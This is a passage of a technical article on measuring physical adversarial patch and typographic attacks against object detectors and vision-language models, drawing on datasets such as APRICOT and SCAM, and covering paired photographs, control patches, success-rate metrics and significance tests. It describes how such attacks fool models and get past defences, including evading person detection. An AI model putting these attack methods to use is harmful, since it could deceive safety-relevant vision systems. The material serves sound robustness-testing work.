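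With pairs, the tester can count both kinds of change. Let $b$ be the share of scenes that the model gets right only in the clean version, and $c$ the share that it gets right only in the attacked version. The drop in accuracy is $b-c$, and over $n$ independent pairs its approximate standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 0.32, $c$ is 0.02 and there are 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 6.9 percentage points. Two unrelated sets of 200 photographs with the same accuracies would give a margin of 8.9 points. Each set would have to be about 1.6 times as large to give the same margin as the pairs.

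### Clean images from another collection

Most of the ready-made attack datasets in Armory include a clean version of each attacked example. The only exception listed in the documentation is APRICOT, whose photographs have no clean counterparts. Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding COCO images instead, but these make up about 97.5% of the combined set, so a program that never reported a patch would nearly always be right. A program could also classify images by their source instead of by whether they contain a patch.

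Neural networks are very good at recognising which dataset an image comes from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, took a million images from each of three large web collections and trained a network to name the source of each one. It was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only about 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%. The researchers tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. As a check, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. The network could then succeed only by memorising images, and the task soon became impossible as they added more images.

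Researchers disagree about what the networks pick up on. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that 20 experts averaged only 45.4% on the same three collections, which is odd if the task depends on what the pictures show. They found that the collections differ in their typical image sizes. Resizing every image to one size doesn't remove this difference, because resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Networks could even tell the collections apart using computer-generated images with no meaningful content.

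Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the real images by content, using features from a general-purpose vision model and no dataset labels. The groups matched the collections little better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program set to produce three groups may sort the images by some other difference, such as whether they show indoor or outdoor scenes.

Either kind of cue would let a program tell APRICOT photographs from COCO images without detecting the attack, so the disagreement hardly matters here. The images also differ greatly in size. A 12-megapixel photograph is about 4,000 pixels wide and has to shrink by a factor of more than six to fit a 600-pixel input, while COCO images are at most 640 pixels on their longer side and hardly shrink at all. But APRICOT's development set has only 138 photographs, compared with the million per collection that Liu and He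 used, so a network trained on it might learn the shortcut less reliably.

Developers can easily check whether a program is reacting to the patch by cutting two regions of the same size from an APRICOT photograph, one with the patch and one without. If the program flags both, it is reacting to something else. Braunegg and colleagues did roughly this when they scored small windows of each photograph. The two crops share the same camera, print session and weather, but they don't show how the model would have responded to the whole scene without the patch.

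### Printing the clean image as well

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial versions of each picture on the same sheet, so both versions had the same printer, paper, light and camera. QR codes in the corners allowed software to straighten the photograph of the sheet and cut out each picture automatically. If the software missed a corner, they discarded the whole photograph, and they typically lost 3% to 6% of the images this way.

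Their destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stop working after printing and photographing, has this exact definition:

$$d=\frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k,y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{\text{adv}},y^k)}\,C(T(X^k_{\text{adv}}),y^k)}{\sum_{k} C(X^k,y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{\text{adv}},y^k)}}$$

$X^k$ is the $k$th clean picture, $X^k_{\text{adv}}$ is its adversarial version and $y^k$ is its true class. $T$ stands for printing and photographing a picture. $C$ is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a bar over $C$ swaps these values. The denominator counts the pictures that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when attacked, both in digital form. The numerator counts how many of those it gets right again after the adversarial version is printed and photographed.

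The formula leaves out the photograph of the clean print, $T(X^k)$, so it counts an attack as having survived even if printing alone would have made the classifier fail on that picture. This matters because, in twelve experiments on randomly chosen pictures, accuracy on the clean versions fell by 1.0 to 10.8 percentage points between the file and the photograph.

The problem is easiest to see in the experiments on preselected pictures. The classifier had identified the digital version of each picture correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, with at least 80% confidence both times. Every attack had therefore worked digitally, so the destruction rate is the classifier's accuracy on the attacked photographs. The table gives the errors for six of these experiments. "Limit" is the most the attack could change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

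| Attack | Limit | Clean photographs misclassified | Attacked photographs misclassified | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 16 | 18.2% | 94.9% | 76.7 |
| One-step | 8 | 22.9% | 85.4% | 62.5 |
| One-step | 2 | 11.1% | 50.5% | 39.4 |
| Iterative, away from the true class | 16 | 6.7% | 40.0% | 33.3 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 16 | 4.2% | 12.5% | 8.3 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 2 | 7.8% | 6.9% | −0.9 |

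The last row gives no sign that any attack survived. Its destruction rate of 93.1% means that 6.9% of the attacks still seemed to work, but the classifier also failed on 7.8% of the clean prints. The clean error rate varies from 4.2% to 22.9% between experiments, which used different pictures and photographs, so each attack needs its own clean prints.

A better destruction rate would count only pictures whose clean print the classifier also recognises. Anyone with the paired results could calculate it by multiplying each term in both sums by $C(T(X^k),y^k)$.

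This way of making pairs suits attacks that alter a whole picture, but it has drawbacks for a patch in a real scene. The "clean" image is a photograph of a printed photograph, so it has already lost some quality, and the model may be less accurate on it than on the scene itself. The print is also flat, so the scene's depth is lost.

### Photographing the scene with and without the patch

A tester can take one photograph with the patch in place and another without it. Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fight Fire with Fire* to test a defence for object detectors. They printed patches from four attack methods and photographed people holding them in 14 situations, with equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes. This gave 1,960 attacked photographs and 1,960 without patches. They reported results for the attacked photographs in seven groups of 280, one for each combination of attack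 and detector. If the photographs were spread evenly, each group had 20 per situation.

This design largely removes the difference in source that affects APRICOT and COCO. But Feng and colleagues match the two sets by situation and describe no procedure for matching individual frames. Without a partner for each photograph, a tester can compare averages but can't count broken and repaired scenes. Feng and colleagues also adjusted the positions, sizes and angles of the patches to get as many adversarial samples as possible. This suits tests of a defence, which need attacks to defend against, but the photographs probably overstate how often the patches work.

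Even matched frames differ a little because clouds move, the person shifts their weight, and the camera may change its focus or exposure. A tripod and fixed camera settings remove some of these differences, but fixed settings also remove any effect the patch would have through automatic exposure.

Taking a clean photograph both before and after the attacked one also shows how often the model's answer changes without the patch. If it changes in 5% of scenes, a similar rate of change between clean and attacked photographs is no evidence that the patch worked. Varying the order of the shots across scenes prevents a steady change, such as fading daylight, from always affecting the same version.

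This method mainly takes time on location. Eykholt and colleagues' fixed-position tests produced pairs this way for a few signs, and REAP includes 44 photographed pairs. APRICOT's volunteers could have removed the card after each attacked photograph and taken a clean one, which would have roughly doubled the number of photographs. Comparing the pairs would have shown how often a detector reported a real bag or bench instead of reacting to the patch.

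### Painting the attack out: SCAM

A team that can't return to a scene can edit the attack out of the photograph. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) did this for typographic attacks, in which someone adds a misleading word to a scene. It tested vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and either match the two or answer in text. A VLM shown a clock beside a note with the word "taxi" may classify the clock as a taxi. The note is a physical attack, but it isn't an adversarial patch in the usual sense, because nobody optimised it and anyone can write one by hand.

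Nine contributors with nine different phones took the 1,162 photographs in SCAM in homes, shops, traffic settings and other places. Each photograph shows an object next to a single sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it by hand. The dataset covers 660 object labels and 206 attack words, in 1,147 combinations. Some of the words matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". The largest earlier dataset of this kind had 1,000 images but only 100 objects and 100 words. Each photograph was labelled with how much of the picture the note covers, then padded with borders to make it square and shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels.

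Each scene exists in three versions:

- SCAM is the photograph with the handwritten word.
- NoSCAM is the same photograph with the note painted over in its own colour. The note stays in the picture, but the word disappears.
- SynthSCAM is the painted version with the word typed back in, in the font Roboto and the colour of the original ink.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 models that match images to text. Such a model turns the image and each possible label into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the image's list is to each label's. The researchers gave each model only two labels, the object and the attack word, and counted the one more similar to the image as its answer. They also asked twelve models that answer in text to choose between the same two options. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model that always chose the attack word would score 0%.

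The matching models' accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points from NoSCAM to SCAM, and 36 points from NoSCAM to SynthSCAM. These averages include twelve models that were less than 90% accurate even without the word. Their accuracy barely changed under attack, and some did slightly better, probably because they can't read well enough for the word to affect them. Without these twelve, the average drop on the handwritten notes is about 30 points. A small drop doesn't always mean that a model is robust, so the clean accuracy should always appear next to it.

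The drops varied widely. One model in OpenAI's CLIP, an early and widely used family of matching models, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. LLaVA is a family of answering models that use this CLIP model to process images. One of its smaller versions fell from 97.5% to 58.4%, but its largest fell only from 99.0% to 84.9%. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from 2024, lost less than three points. Telling the answering models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference.

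NoSCAM keeps the note, so the drop from NoSCAM to SCAM measures the effect of the word alone. A blank note might also distract a model by hiding part of the background or drawing attention away from the object, but measuring that would require a photograph without a note.

But the painting creates a new difference between the versions, because real paper has shading, texture and perhaps a crease, while the painted area is one flat colour. This probably has little effect on models that weren't trained on these images, most of which were close to 99% accurate on NoSCAM. It would be a serious problem for an attack detector trained on SCAM and NoSCAM, which could learn that flat notes are safe. NoSCAM and SynthSCAM are a fairer pair for training a detector, because both contain the painted area and differ only in the typed word.

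Sticky notes are also unusually easy to edit. To remove one of APRICOT's patches, someone would have to fill in whatever was behind it, such as a patterned rug or the edge of a table. Software can generate a plausible background, but part of the "clean" image would then be a guess.

### Do typed words match handwritten ones?

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed attacks closely mirror handwritten ones and can reliably replace them. If so, researchers could add words to existing pictures by computer and would rarely need to photograph real notes. With three versions of each scene, researchers can test this conclusion one photograph at a time.

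The table below combines their two 2×2 tables. It gives the average number of photographs with each outcome for the 87 matching models with more than 90% accuracy on NoSCAM and for the 12 answering models. An attack "works" if the model chooses the attack word.

| Handwritten attack | Typed attack | Matching models | Answering models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 648 | 741 |
| Fails | Works | 154 | 96 |
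| Works | Fails | 18 | 124 |
| Works | Works | 341 | 201 |

For the matching models, the handwritten word works in $18+341=359$ photographs (31%) and the typed word in $154+341=495$ (43%). The typed attack succeeds over a third more often, so the claim that the two are equally effective doesn't hold for these models.

The typed and handwritten attacks succeed on many of the same photographs. They have the same result in 85% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if their successes were unrelated. When the results differ, usually only the typed word works (154 photographs, compared with 18 for the handwritten word). Clear type may be easier to read than handwriting, and the models' training images probably contain far more printed words than handwritten ones.

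The answering models show the opposite pattern. The handwritten word works in about as many photographs (325, or 28%) as the typed word (297, or 26%), but the two attacks have different results in 220 photographs (19%). Only the handwritten word works in 124 of these, and only the typed word works in the other 96. The typed word therefore works in only 62% of the photographs in which the handwritten word works (201 of 325).

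When a typed word fails to fool a matching model, the handwritten word also fails 97% of the time ($648/666$). A developer can therefore use typed words as a strict first test for these models, although they will overstate the danger. For the answering models, the figure is 86% ($741/865$), so a typed test would miss a fair number of handwritten attacks that work.

Testing with typed words can also mislead someone choosing between models. A MetaCLIP model was right on 79.9% of the handwritten images and 58.9% of the typed ones. A large NLLB-CLIP model scored 73.9% and 75.4%. The MetaCLIP model is six points better against handwriting, but it would be more than 16 points behind in a test with typed words.

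All these counts are averages over models that vary a great deal. For the matching models, both attacks work in an average of 341 photographs, with a standard deviation of 151.

The disagreements also have no baseline. A model's answer would sometimes change if the same person or someone else wrote the word again on a new note. It may also change for the same image if the model's settings allow some randomness. If answers to two handwritten versions differed in 15% of photographs, the 19% for handwriting and type would be unremarkable. A second handwritten note in a few hundred scenes would provide a baseline, preferably in another person's writing, because the current comparison uses only nine contributors' handwriting and one font.

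The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the one Westerhoff and colleagues make. Typed words reveal the same general weakness as handwritten ones, and their average success rate against answering models is similar. But they don't reliably predict how large the effect will be for a given matching model, or which photographs will fool a given answering model.

### Why a control patch is needed too

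A clean counterpart shows what happens when someone adds a patch, but any added object can change a model's answer. It covers part of the scene, introduces sharp edges and may be the brightest thing in the picture. A control patch, which has the same size and position but no adversarial pattern, separates these effects:

$$\underbrace{R_{\text{attack}}-R_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{control}}-R_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{effect of any such object}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{attack}}-R_{\text{control}})}_{\text{effect of the pattern}}$$

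Each $R$ is the share of images in which the model makes the error. In Thys and colleagues' digital test, for example, their best patch reduced the detection of people by 74 percentage points, and a noise patch reduced it by about 13.

The photographs by Feng and colleagues show why matching matters for defences too. Their defence looks for places where the detector finds a person with low confidence, inserts a small picture there, such as a zebra, and raises an alarm if the detector fails to find the zebra. On the printed patches it scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the F1 measure, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms (1 is perfect). But the people in the comparison photographs have no patch, so the results can't rule out that a plain piece of card held across the chest would also weaken the detection of a person and set off the alarm.

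The right control depends on the question. A plain grey card, used as the control in the conditional attack success rate, shows the effect of covering part of the scene and adding an outline. It lacks the bright colours of a typical patch, so it can't show whether those colours alone would fool the model. An ordinary colourful poster tests that better. Another control is the adversarial pattern cut into small squares and shuffled, which keeps its colours and fine texture but destroys its arrangement. For a targeted attack, a printed photograph of the target is also useful. If a picture of an apple makes a detector report an apple as often as an "apple" patch does, optimising the patch achieved little. Any control should be made with the same printer and card as the attack.

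Braunegg and colleagues used random noise as a control when training their patch detectors. They made three training sets by digitally adding patches of various shapes to COCO images. The first had adversarial patches at full intensity, the second had them at a range of intensities, and the third had patches of random noise. On each set, they trained one detector to find both patches and COCO objects and another to find only patches. They tested all six detectors on the printed patches in APRICOT's test set.

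The table gives each detector's average precision. For the lenient score, a detection is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The strict score is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so more accurate boxes raise it.

| Patches used in training | Patches and objects, lenient | Patches and objects, strict | Patches only, lenient | Patches only, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, full intensity | 0.943 | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.540 |
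| Adversarial, mixed intensity | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.615 | 0.447 |
| Random noise | 0.936 | 0.635 | 0.478 | 0.329 |

When the detectors were also trained to detect ordinary objects, training on noise worked almost as well as training on adversarial patches, with lenient scores of 0.936 and 0.943. The gap is small enough that repeating the training might reverse it. The noise-trained detector was never trained on adversarial patterns, so it must have found the printed patches by other cues. Braunegg and colleagues conclude that shape, colour and strong texture were enough. The detectors' false alarms on colourful, textured objects fit this explanation.

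A detector that relies on general appearance may also find patches from new attack methods, which helps defenders. But it may also flag a harmless poster, and an attacker could evade the detector by using duller colours.

The gap was much wider when the detectors learned only patches. The noise-trained detector scored 0.478 on the lenient measure, compared with 0.615 for the detector trained on mixed-intensity adversarial patches and 0.739 for the one trained on full-intensity patches. It still found 74% of the patches, against 89% for the best of the three, so false alarms probably explain much of its low score. A detector that has also learned what bags and umbrellas look like is less likely to mistake them for patches. The noise-trained detector had to distinguish patches from everything else using only what it had learned from noise, and the printed patches don't look much like noise.

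The wider gap may only show that the other two detectors learned the usual colours and swirls of adversarial patches, rather than what makes a pattern adversarial. Braunegg and colleagues used the same general method to make the training patches and the printed ones. Random noise is a poor control because it differs from the adversarial patches in colour and texture as well as in its effect on a model. Shuffled adversarial patches would be a closer match. If a detector trained on those also scored about 0.74, the arrangement of the pattern would hardly affect the score.

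The test photographs need controls as well. Every card in APRICOT carries an adversarial pattern, so the scores in the table don't measure how often these detectors would flag a harmless card of the same size. Researchers could measure this by printing a few shuffled patches and photographing them in the same places.

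## Which file formats and scores make the comparison repeatable?

Clean and control photographs only help other researchers if the files record which images belong together. Even then, two teams using the same images and models can publish different success rates if they calculate the rate differently.

### APRICOT's annotation files

Braunegg and colleagues distribute APRICOT's labels in COCO's JSON layout, so existing COCO software can read them. They added fields for the patches.

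| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Categories | COCO's classes, plus "adversarial patch" as number 12 |
| Models | The attacked detectors, each with an identifier, a name and a link to the exact pretrained version |
| Patches | The 60 patches, each with a name, an identifier, its target class, the model used to make it and its shape |
| Images | The photographs, listed as in COCO |
| Annotations | The bounding boxes, with the viewing angle and the warp label |
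| Info | General information about the dataset |

The patch record gives the target class, which shows whether a detection is a targeted success. It also gives the attacked model, which shows whether the test is white-box. It links to the exact model because two detectors with the same name can have different trained parameters, as probably happened when Ma and colleagues tested APRICOT.

The records identify classes by number, which can cause mistakes. COCO numbers its 80 classes from 1 to 90, skipping some numbers, including 12. Many programs renumber the classes without gaps, and if they count from 1, number 12 becomes "stop sign". Armory's object class numbers start at 1 in versions up to 0.13.1 and at 0 in later versions. A script that mixes the two systems would compare each class with its neighbour on the list and count most targeted successes as failures. Checking one photograph by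 hand would reveal the problem.

### Three files for each set

The development and test sets each come with three annotation files. One contains only the patches, and the documentation recommends it for testing patch detectors.

Another annotation file covers only ordinary objects, such as benches and bags. It is meant for measuring how well a detector finds these objects with and without a defence. If a defence blacks out a real bag along with the patch, this score will fall even if the attack success rate is low. The score can't measure performance on clean scenes because every photograph contains a patch.

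The third file covers both patches and objects. The documentation doesn't name an experiment for it, but it suits detectors trained to find both, like the best patch detector in the original paper. An ordinary detector has no patch class, so it would score zero for that class on this file, which would lower its average.

Braunegg and colleagues wrote in their paper that the photographs had no such object labels. The team probably added them later, since both the project's documentation and Armory's now describe them, but neither gives a date.

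Anyone comparing a new result with the published success rates should therefore keep the original rule on box size. For a new analysis, the object labels allow a better rule, such as ignoring any detection that matches a labelled object of the same class. That would exclude a real bag beside the patch even if the two were the same size, but it wouldn't exclude objects that the annotators had overlooked.

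### Can the photographer, place and camera be recovered?

The documentation lists no field for the photographer, the place or the camera, but some of this information may be recoverable from the photographs. Phones normally record the camera model, the time and often the location in EXIF data, which stays in the files unless someone removes it before release. Even without EXIF data, the images' exact dimensions may distinguish some phone models, and a person can recognise the same café in two pictures.

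Two patches photographed in the same café on the same day with the same model of phone probably had the same photographer. A user could try to sort the 60 patches into 20 groups of three this way, although only the original team could confirm the groups. The original download is the best source for the EXIF data, because Armory supplies the photographs as pixel arrays.

### Armory's paired record

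DARPA (2021), the US defence research agency, describes Armory as part of its GARD programme. The toolkit takes many of its attacks from an open library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. For most of its ready-made attack datasets, it returns each example in this form:

$$\big((\text{clean image},\ \text{adversarial image}),\ \text{clean label}\big)$$

The tester runs the model on the clean and attacked images and compares both answers with the same label, because the attack doesn't change what the image shows. The two images are supplied together, so nobody has to match them by file name.

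APRICOT is the "lone exception" in Armory's documentation to the pairing of clean and attacked images. It has no clean versions of its photographs, so the toolkit returns only the attacked photograph and its labels. A program written for pairs therefore needs a separate branch for APRICOT, and that branch can't calculate how much performance drops from clean to attacked images.

Every user of a ready-made pair gets the same images, which makes results repeatable. However, these images leave out attacks whose pattern is adapted to a particular defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that such attacks can get past many existing defences.

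Armory's *Scenarios*, a page of standard tests and baseline results, shows why accuracy on clean and attacked images should be reported together. In one test, a classifier of overhead images was 93% accurate on clean images and 23% accurate under a digital patch attack. With JPEG compression as a defence, the figures were 92% and 21%, so the defence barely affected clean accuracy but didn't help against the patch. Against a subtler attack spread over the whole image, it raised accuracy from 6% to 40%. The page also gives the software version behind each set of results, which anyone repeating them would need.

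These averages don't show whether the same images failed with and without the defence. To check that, testers have to save the result for each image, but Armory's paired record, as documented, has no identifier to link a result to its image.

Relying on one toolkit is also risky because software becomes outdated. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, an index entry for Armory's code, lists the last change as January 2024, and its *armory-library* entry lists July 2025 for a related library by the same developers. Plain files that any program can read are likely to stay usable for longer.

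### A minimal record for each image

A new dataset could store one short record per image. This example describes the attacked version of a scene:

```json
{
  "image_id": "0412-attack",
  "pair_id": "0412",
  "version": "attack",
  "scene_id": "cafe-03",
  "photographer_id": "P07",
  "camera_id": "C07",
  "patch_id": "apple-circle-05",
  "print_id": "apple-circle-05-copy-2",
  "patch_box": [1480, 920, 490, 490],
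  "split": "test"
}
```

The clean, control and attacked versions share a `pair_id`. The `scene_id` identifies the place, which may have several pairs. The `patch_id` identifies the digital pattern, and the `print_id` identifies one printed copy, because two copies can differ in colour. A control card gets its own patch and print identifiers.

The clean image has no patch, but its record should still include the box where the patch will be. For a false positive attack like APRICOT's, the tester needs that box to check whether the detector already reported something there.

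Before release, a short program should check the records to confirm that every pair is complete and that no photographer appears in both the development and test sets. It can also calculate a checksum for each image, a short code that changes if the file does, so later users can confirm they have the same images.

### Four scores from the same hundred scenes

Suppose a team photographs 100 scenes in three versions: clean, with a plain grey card and with an adversarial patch. A model is right on 90 clean images, 80 with the grey card and 50 with the patch. The paired results show that the patch breaks 36 of the 80 scenes that the model gets right with the grey card:

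| | Right with patch | Wrong with patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with grey card | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Wrong with grey card | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raw attack success rate (ASR) is simply the share of attacked images on which the model is wrong.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark of simulated attacks, use a relative drop instead:

$$\text{ASR}=1-\frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

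$M$ is any measure of performance, such as average precision or recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). The example uses accuracy.

A tester can also subtract the error rate with the control from the error rate with the patch. The fourth score is the conditional attack success rate (cASR), which Liang and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}f_i$$

$G$ is the set of images that the model gets right with a grey patch, $|G|$ is the number of images in that set, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model gets image $i$ wrong with the adversarial patch and 0 otherwise.

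| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 50/100 | 50% | How often is the model wrong when the patch is present? |
| Relative drop from clean | 1 − 50/90 | 44% | How much of its clean performance does the model lose? |
| Control subtracted | 50% − 20% | 30 points | How many more errors per hundred scenes does the patch cause than a plain card? |
| Conditional ASR | 36/80 | 45% | How many of the scenes that the model gets right with a plain card does the patch break? |

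Raw attack success rate (ASR) is useful for estimating how often a system will fail near an adversarial patch, whatever the reason. It is poor for comparing attacks on different models, because an attack on a weak model scores high even if the patch does nothing.

The relative drop corrects for mistakes on clean images, but only on average. In the example, if the 50 scenes that the model gets right with the patch are all among the 90 it gets right without the patch, the patch broke 40 of the 90, or 44%. If those 50 instead include all ten scenes that the model got wrong without the patch, the patch broke 50 of the 90, or 56%. The formula gives 44% in both cases. But it needs only two averages, so it also works without pairs.

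Lian and colleagues' formula also counts the effect of covering part of the object as part of the attack. They render a version of each scene with random noise in place of the attack, but the formula doesn't use the score for that version. Replacing $M_{\text{clean}}$ with that score would remove most of the effect of covering the object.

Subtracting the control isolates the average effect of the adversarial pattern. Liang and colleagues object that this can understate an attack when the grey card already causes many failures. If the model failed on 70 scenes with the grey card and the adversarial patch made it fail on the other 30 as well, subtraction would give 30 points, the same as in the example, while conditional ASR would be 100%. Both scores are reasonable, since the patch added 30 failures and no more were possible.

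Conditional ASR has a different weakness because it ignores the six scenes in which the model was wrong with the grey card and right with the patch. The patch was designed to cause errors, so these were probably borderline cases in which a slight change in light or position between the two photographs changed the result. Similar chance changes would also account for some of the 36 broken scenes. Subtracting the six from the 36 lowers the rate from 45% to $(36-6)/80=37.5\%$.

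Even a second photograph of the same grey card would usually give a conditional ASR above zero, so a team that works with real photographs should photograph the card twice in each scene and report the second photograph's score as a baseline.

Instead of choosing one score, a paper can publish the number of scenes with each of the eight combinations of right and wrong answers across the three versions. Readers could then calculate all four scores.

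### No box, a box on the patch or a box elsewhere

Liang and colleagues developed conditional ASR to compare object detectors with vision-language models (VLMs) that answer a request with a bounding box. They tested six detectors and five VLMs with up to 4 billion parameters, and optimised a separate white-box patch against each model. They inserted every patch digitally, so their success rates don't reflect any losses from printing or photographing the patches.

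The main test used 331 images, each with exactly one person, from COCO, PASCAL VOC and AdvT-Shirt-1K. Another 999 came from the Waymo Open Dataset of street scenes recorded from vehicles. The software centred each patch on the person and made its sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. A model was right if one of its boxes overlapped the person's true box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

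They divided the failures into three types:

- In an omission, the model gives no valid box.
- In a substitution, it draws a box on the patch, with an IoU of at least 0.5.
- In a displacement, it draws a box that matches neither the person nor the patch.

The three rates add up to the conditional ASR, apart from rounding. The next table gives selected results as percentages of the images that each model got right with the grey patch.

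| Model | Images | Conditional ASR | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | Main test | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| | Street | 86.1 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny (detector) | Main test | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| | Street | 62.1 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
| YOLO-World (detector) | Main test | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| | Street | 25.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
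| InternVL3-2B (VLM) | Main test | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| | Street | 35.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (VLM) | Main test | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| | Street | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (VLM) | Main test | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| | Street | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 |

In the main test, the VLMs' rates ranged from 9.2% to 57.7% and the detectors' from 18.2% to 78.3%. The ranges overlap so much that replacing a detector with a VLM does not guarantee better protection.

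The type of failure depended largely on how a model writes its answer. InternVL3 begins a box with a special marker, and the attack made that marker less likely, so the box usually disappeared. Qwen3-VL writes coordinates as ordinary text, with no single marker for the attack to suppress, so it always produced a box, but sometimes in the wrong place. The lower rates for models of this kind may therefore mean the attack was poorly suited to them, and an attack designed to move the box might do better.

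Liang and colleagues consider omissions less dangerous than misplaced boxes because a missing box signals an error to the rest of the system, while a misplaced box looks like a normal answer. But every test image contained a person. When a security camera films an empty street, no box is the correct answer, so a missing box wouldn't signal an error there, and an omission is what someone trying to avoid the camera wants. Images without people would also show whether a model that always draws a box reports people who aren't there.

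### When a low conditional score misleads

InternVL3's conditional ASR was 35.4% on the street images, compared with 57.7% in the main test. The lower score doesn't make the model a good choice for a car, because it found only 27.6% of the people in the clean street images. Conditional ASR covers only the 305 of 999 images that the model got right with the grey patch.

Those 305 images are 30.5% of the total, so InternVL3 did slightly better with the grey patch than without it. The patch may have drawn the model's attention to the person. If so, the grey patch wasn't a neutral control for this model, and the score should appear next to the accuracy on clean and grey-patch images.

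Each model also has its own set $G$, so two models' scores are usually computed on different images. In the main test, YOLO-World scored 18.2% and Qwen3-VL 20.1%, and Liang and colleagues report no significance test. A fairer comparison would use only the images that both models get right with the grey patch.

### Settings that change the result

A detector's confidence threshold can change its score more than the choice of model does. Grounding DINO Tiny had a conditional ASR of 4.5% at a threshold of 0.1, 63.6% at 0.3 (the setting used in the table) and 81.2% at 0.4. A low threshold keeps more boxes, and a model counts as correct if any box matches the person. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so it favours a detector that reports many boxes over a VLM that usually reports one.

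Rewording the request can change a VLM's rate, so a ranking based on one prompt may not hold for another. MiniCPM-V had the lowest rate of all eleven models, 9.2%, with the prompt used to optimise its patch. With three other wordings of the same request, its rate was 19.7%, 30.1% and 42.7%. The rate for LFM2.5-VL, another VLM, fell from 14.3% with the original prompt to between 1.3% and 2.3% with the others.

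The required overlap also has a large effect. When Liang and colleagues raised the minimum IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, while InternVL3's rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%. Missing boxes fail at any threshold, and a stricter one also fails boxes that are slightly misplaced. Their formula implies that they reselected the grey-patch images at 0.9. If they kept the original selection, some of Qwen3-VL's increase would come from boxes that were already imprecise with the grey patch.

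Testers should publish the raw output for each image as well as the scores. For a detector, they should include every box with its class and confidence, even boxes well below the usual threshold. For a VLM, they should include the full answer and the exact prompt. The file should also identify the model version and the input size. Other researchers could then apply a different threshold or scoring formula without running the model again.

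### Testing paired results

McNemar's test checks whether a difference between two paired results could easily be due to chance. It uses only the scenes in which the results differ. In the example, $b=36$ scenes were right only with the grey card and $c=6$ only with the patch, both given here as counts. If the pattern had no effect, each of these 42 scenes would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The usual statistic is

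$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{30^2}{42}\approx21.4$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With fewer than about 25 differing scenes, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better. For 42 tosses, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6, in either direction, is about three in a million.

McNemar's test shows that the patch has a larger effect than the grey card, but it doesn't measure how much larger. The margin-of-error formula for paired results gives a difference of 30 percentage points, plus or minus about 11. McNemar's test applies to this difference and not directly to conditional ASR, because conditional ASR leaves out the six scenes that changed in the opposite direction.

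Totals alone aren't enough for the test. The model in the example was right on 90 clean images and 80 with the grey card, which could come from several combinations of changes:

| Right only when clean | Right only with grey card | Drop | Probability if the card has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 points | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 points | 0.04 |
| 18 | 8 | 10 points | 0.08 |

The same ten-point drop is strong evidence in the top row but weak evidence in the bottom one. Readers cannot tell which case applies if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

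The same method can compare two defences or two models on the same images, so it also works on APRICOT.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is wrong if one person photographed many of them. A grouped version calculates $b-c$ for each photographer, then reverses the signs of these results in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the real one. With 18 photographers, there are 262,144 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With five, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so a team needs at least six photographers to reach the 5% level. APRICOT's development set probably has only two, so its p-value can't fall below 0.5, however different the defences are.

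## Can patches be inserted by computer instead of printed?

Digital insertion removes many of the difficulties of testing with prints. The clean and attacked images are identical outside the patch, so a passing cloud or a change in exposure can't explain a difference in the model's output. A program can process thousands of photographs in a few hours, and adding a control patch only takes another run. The tester can also optimise a new patch for every model and defence, whereas APRICOT's sixty patches are fixed and target three detectors from 2019.

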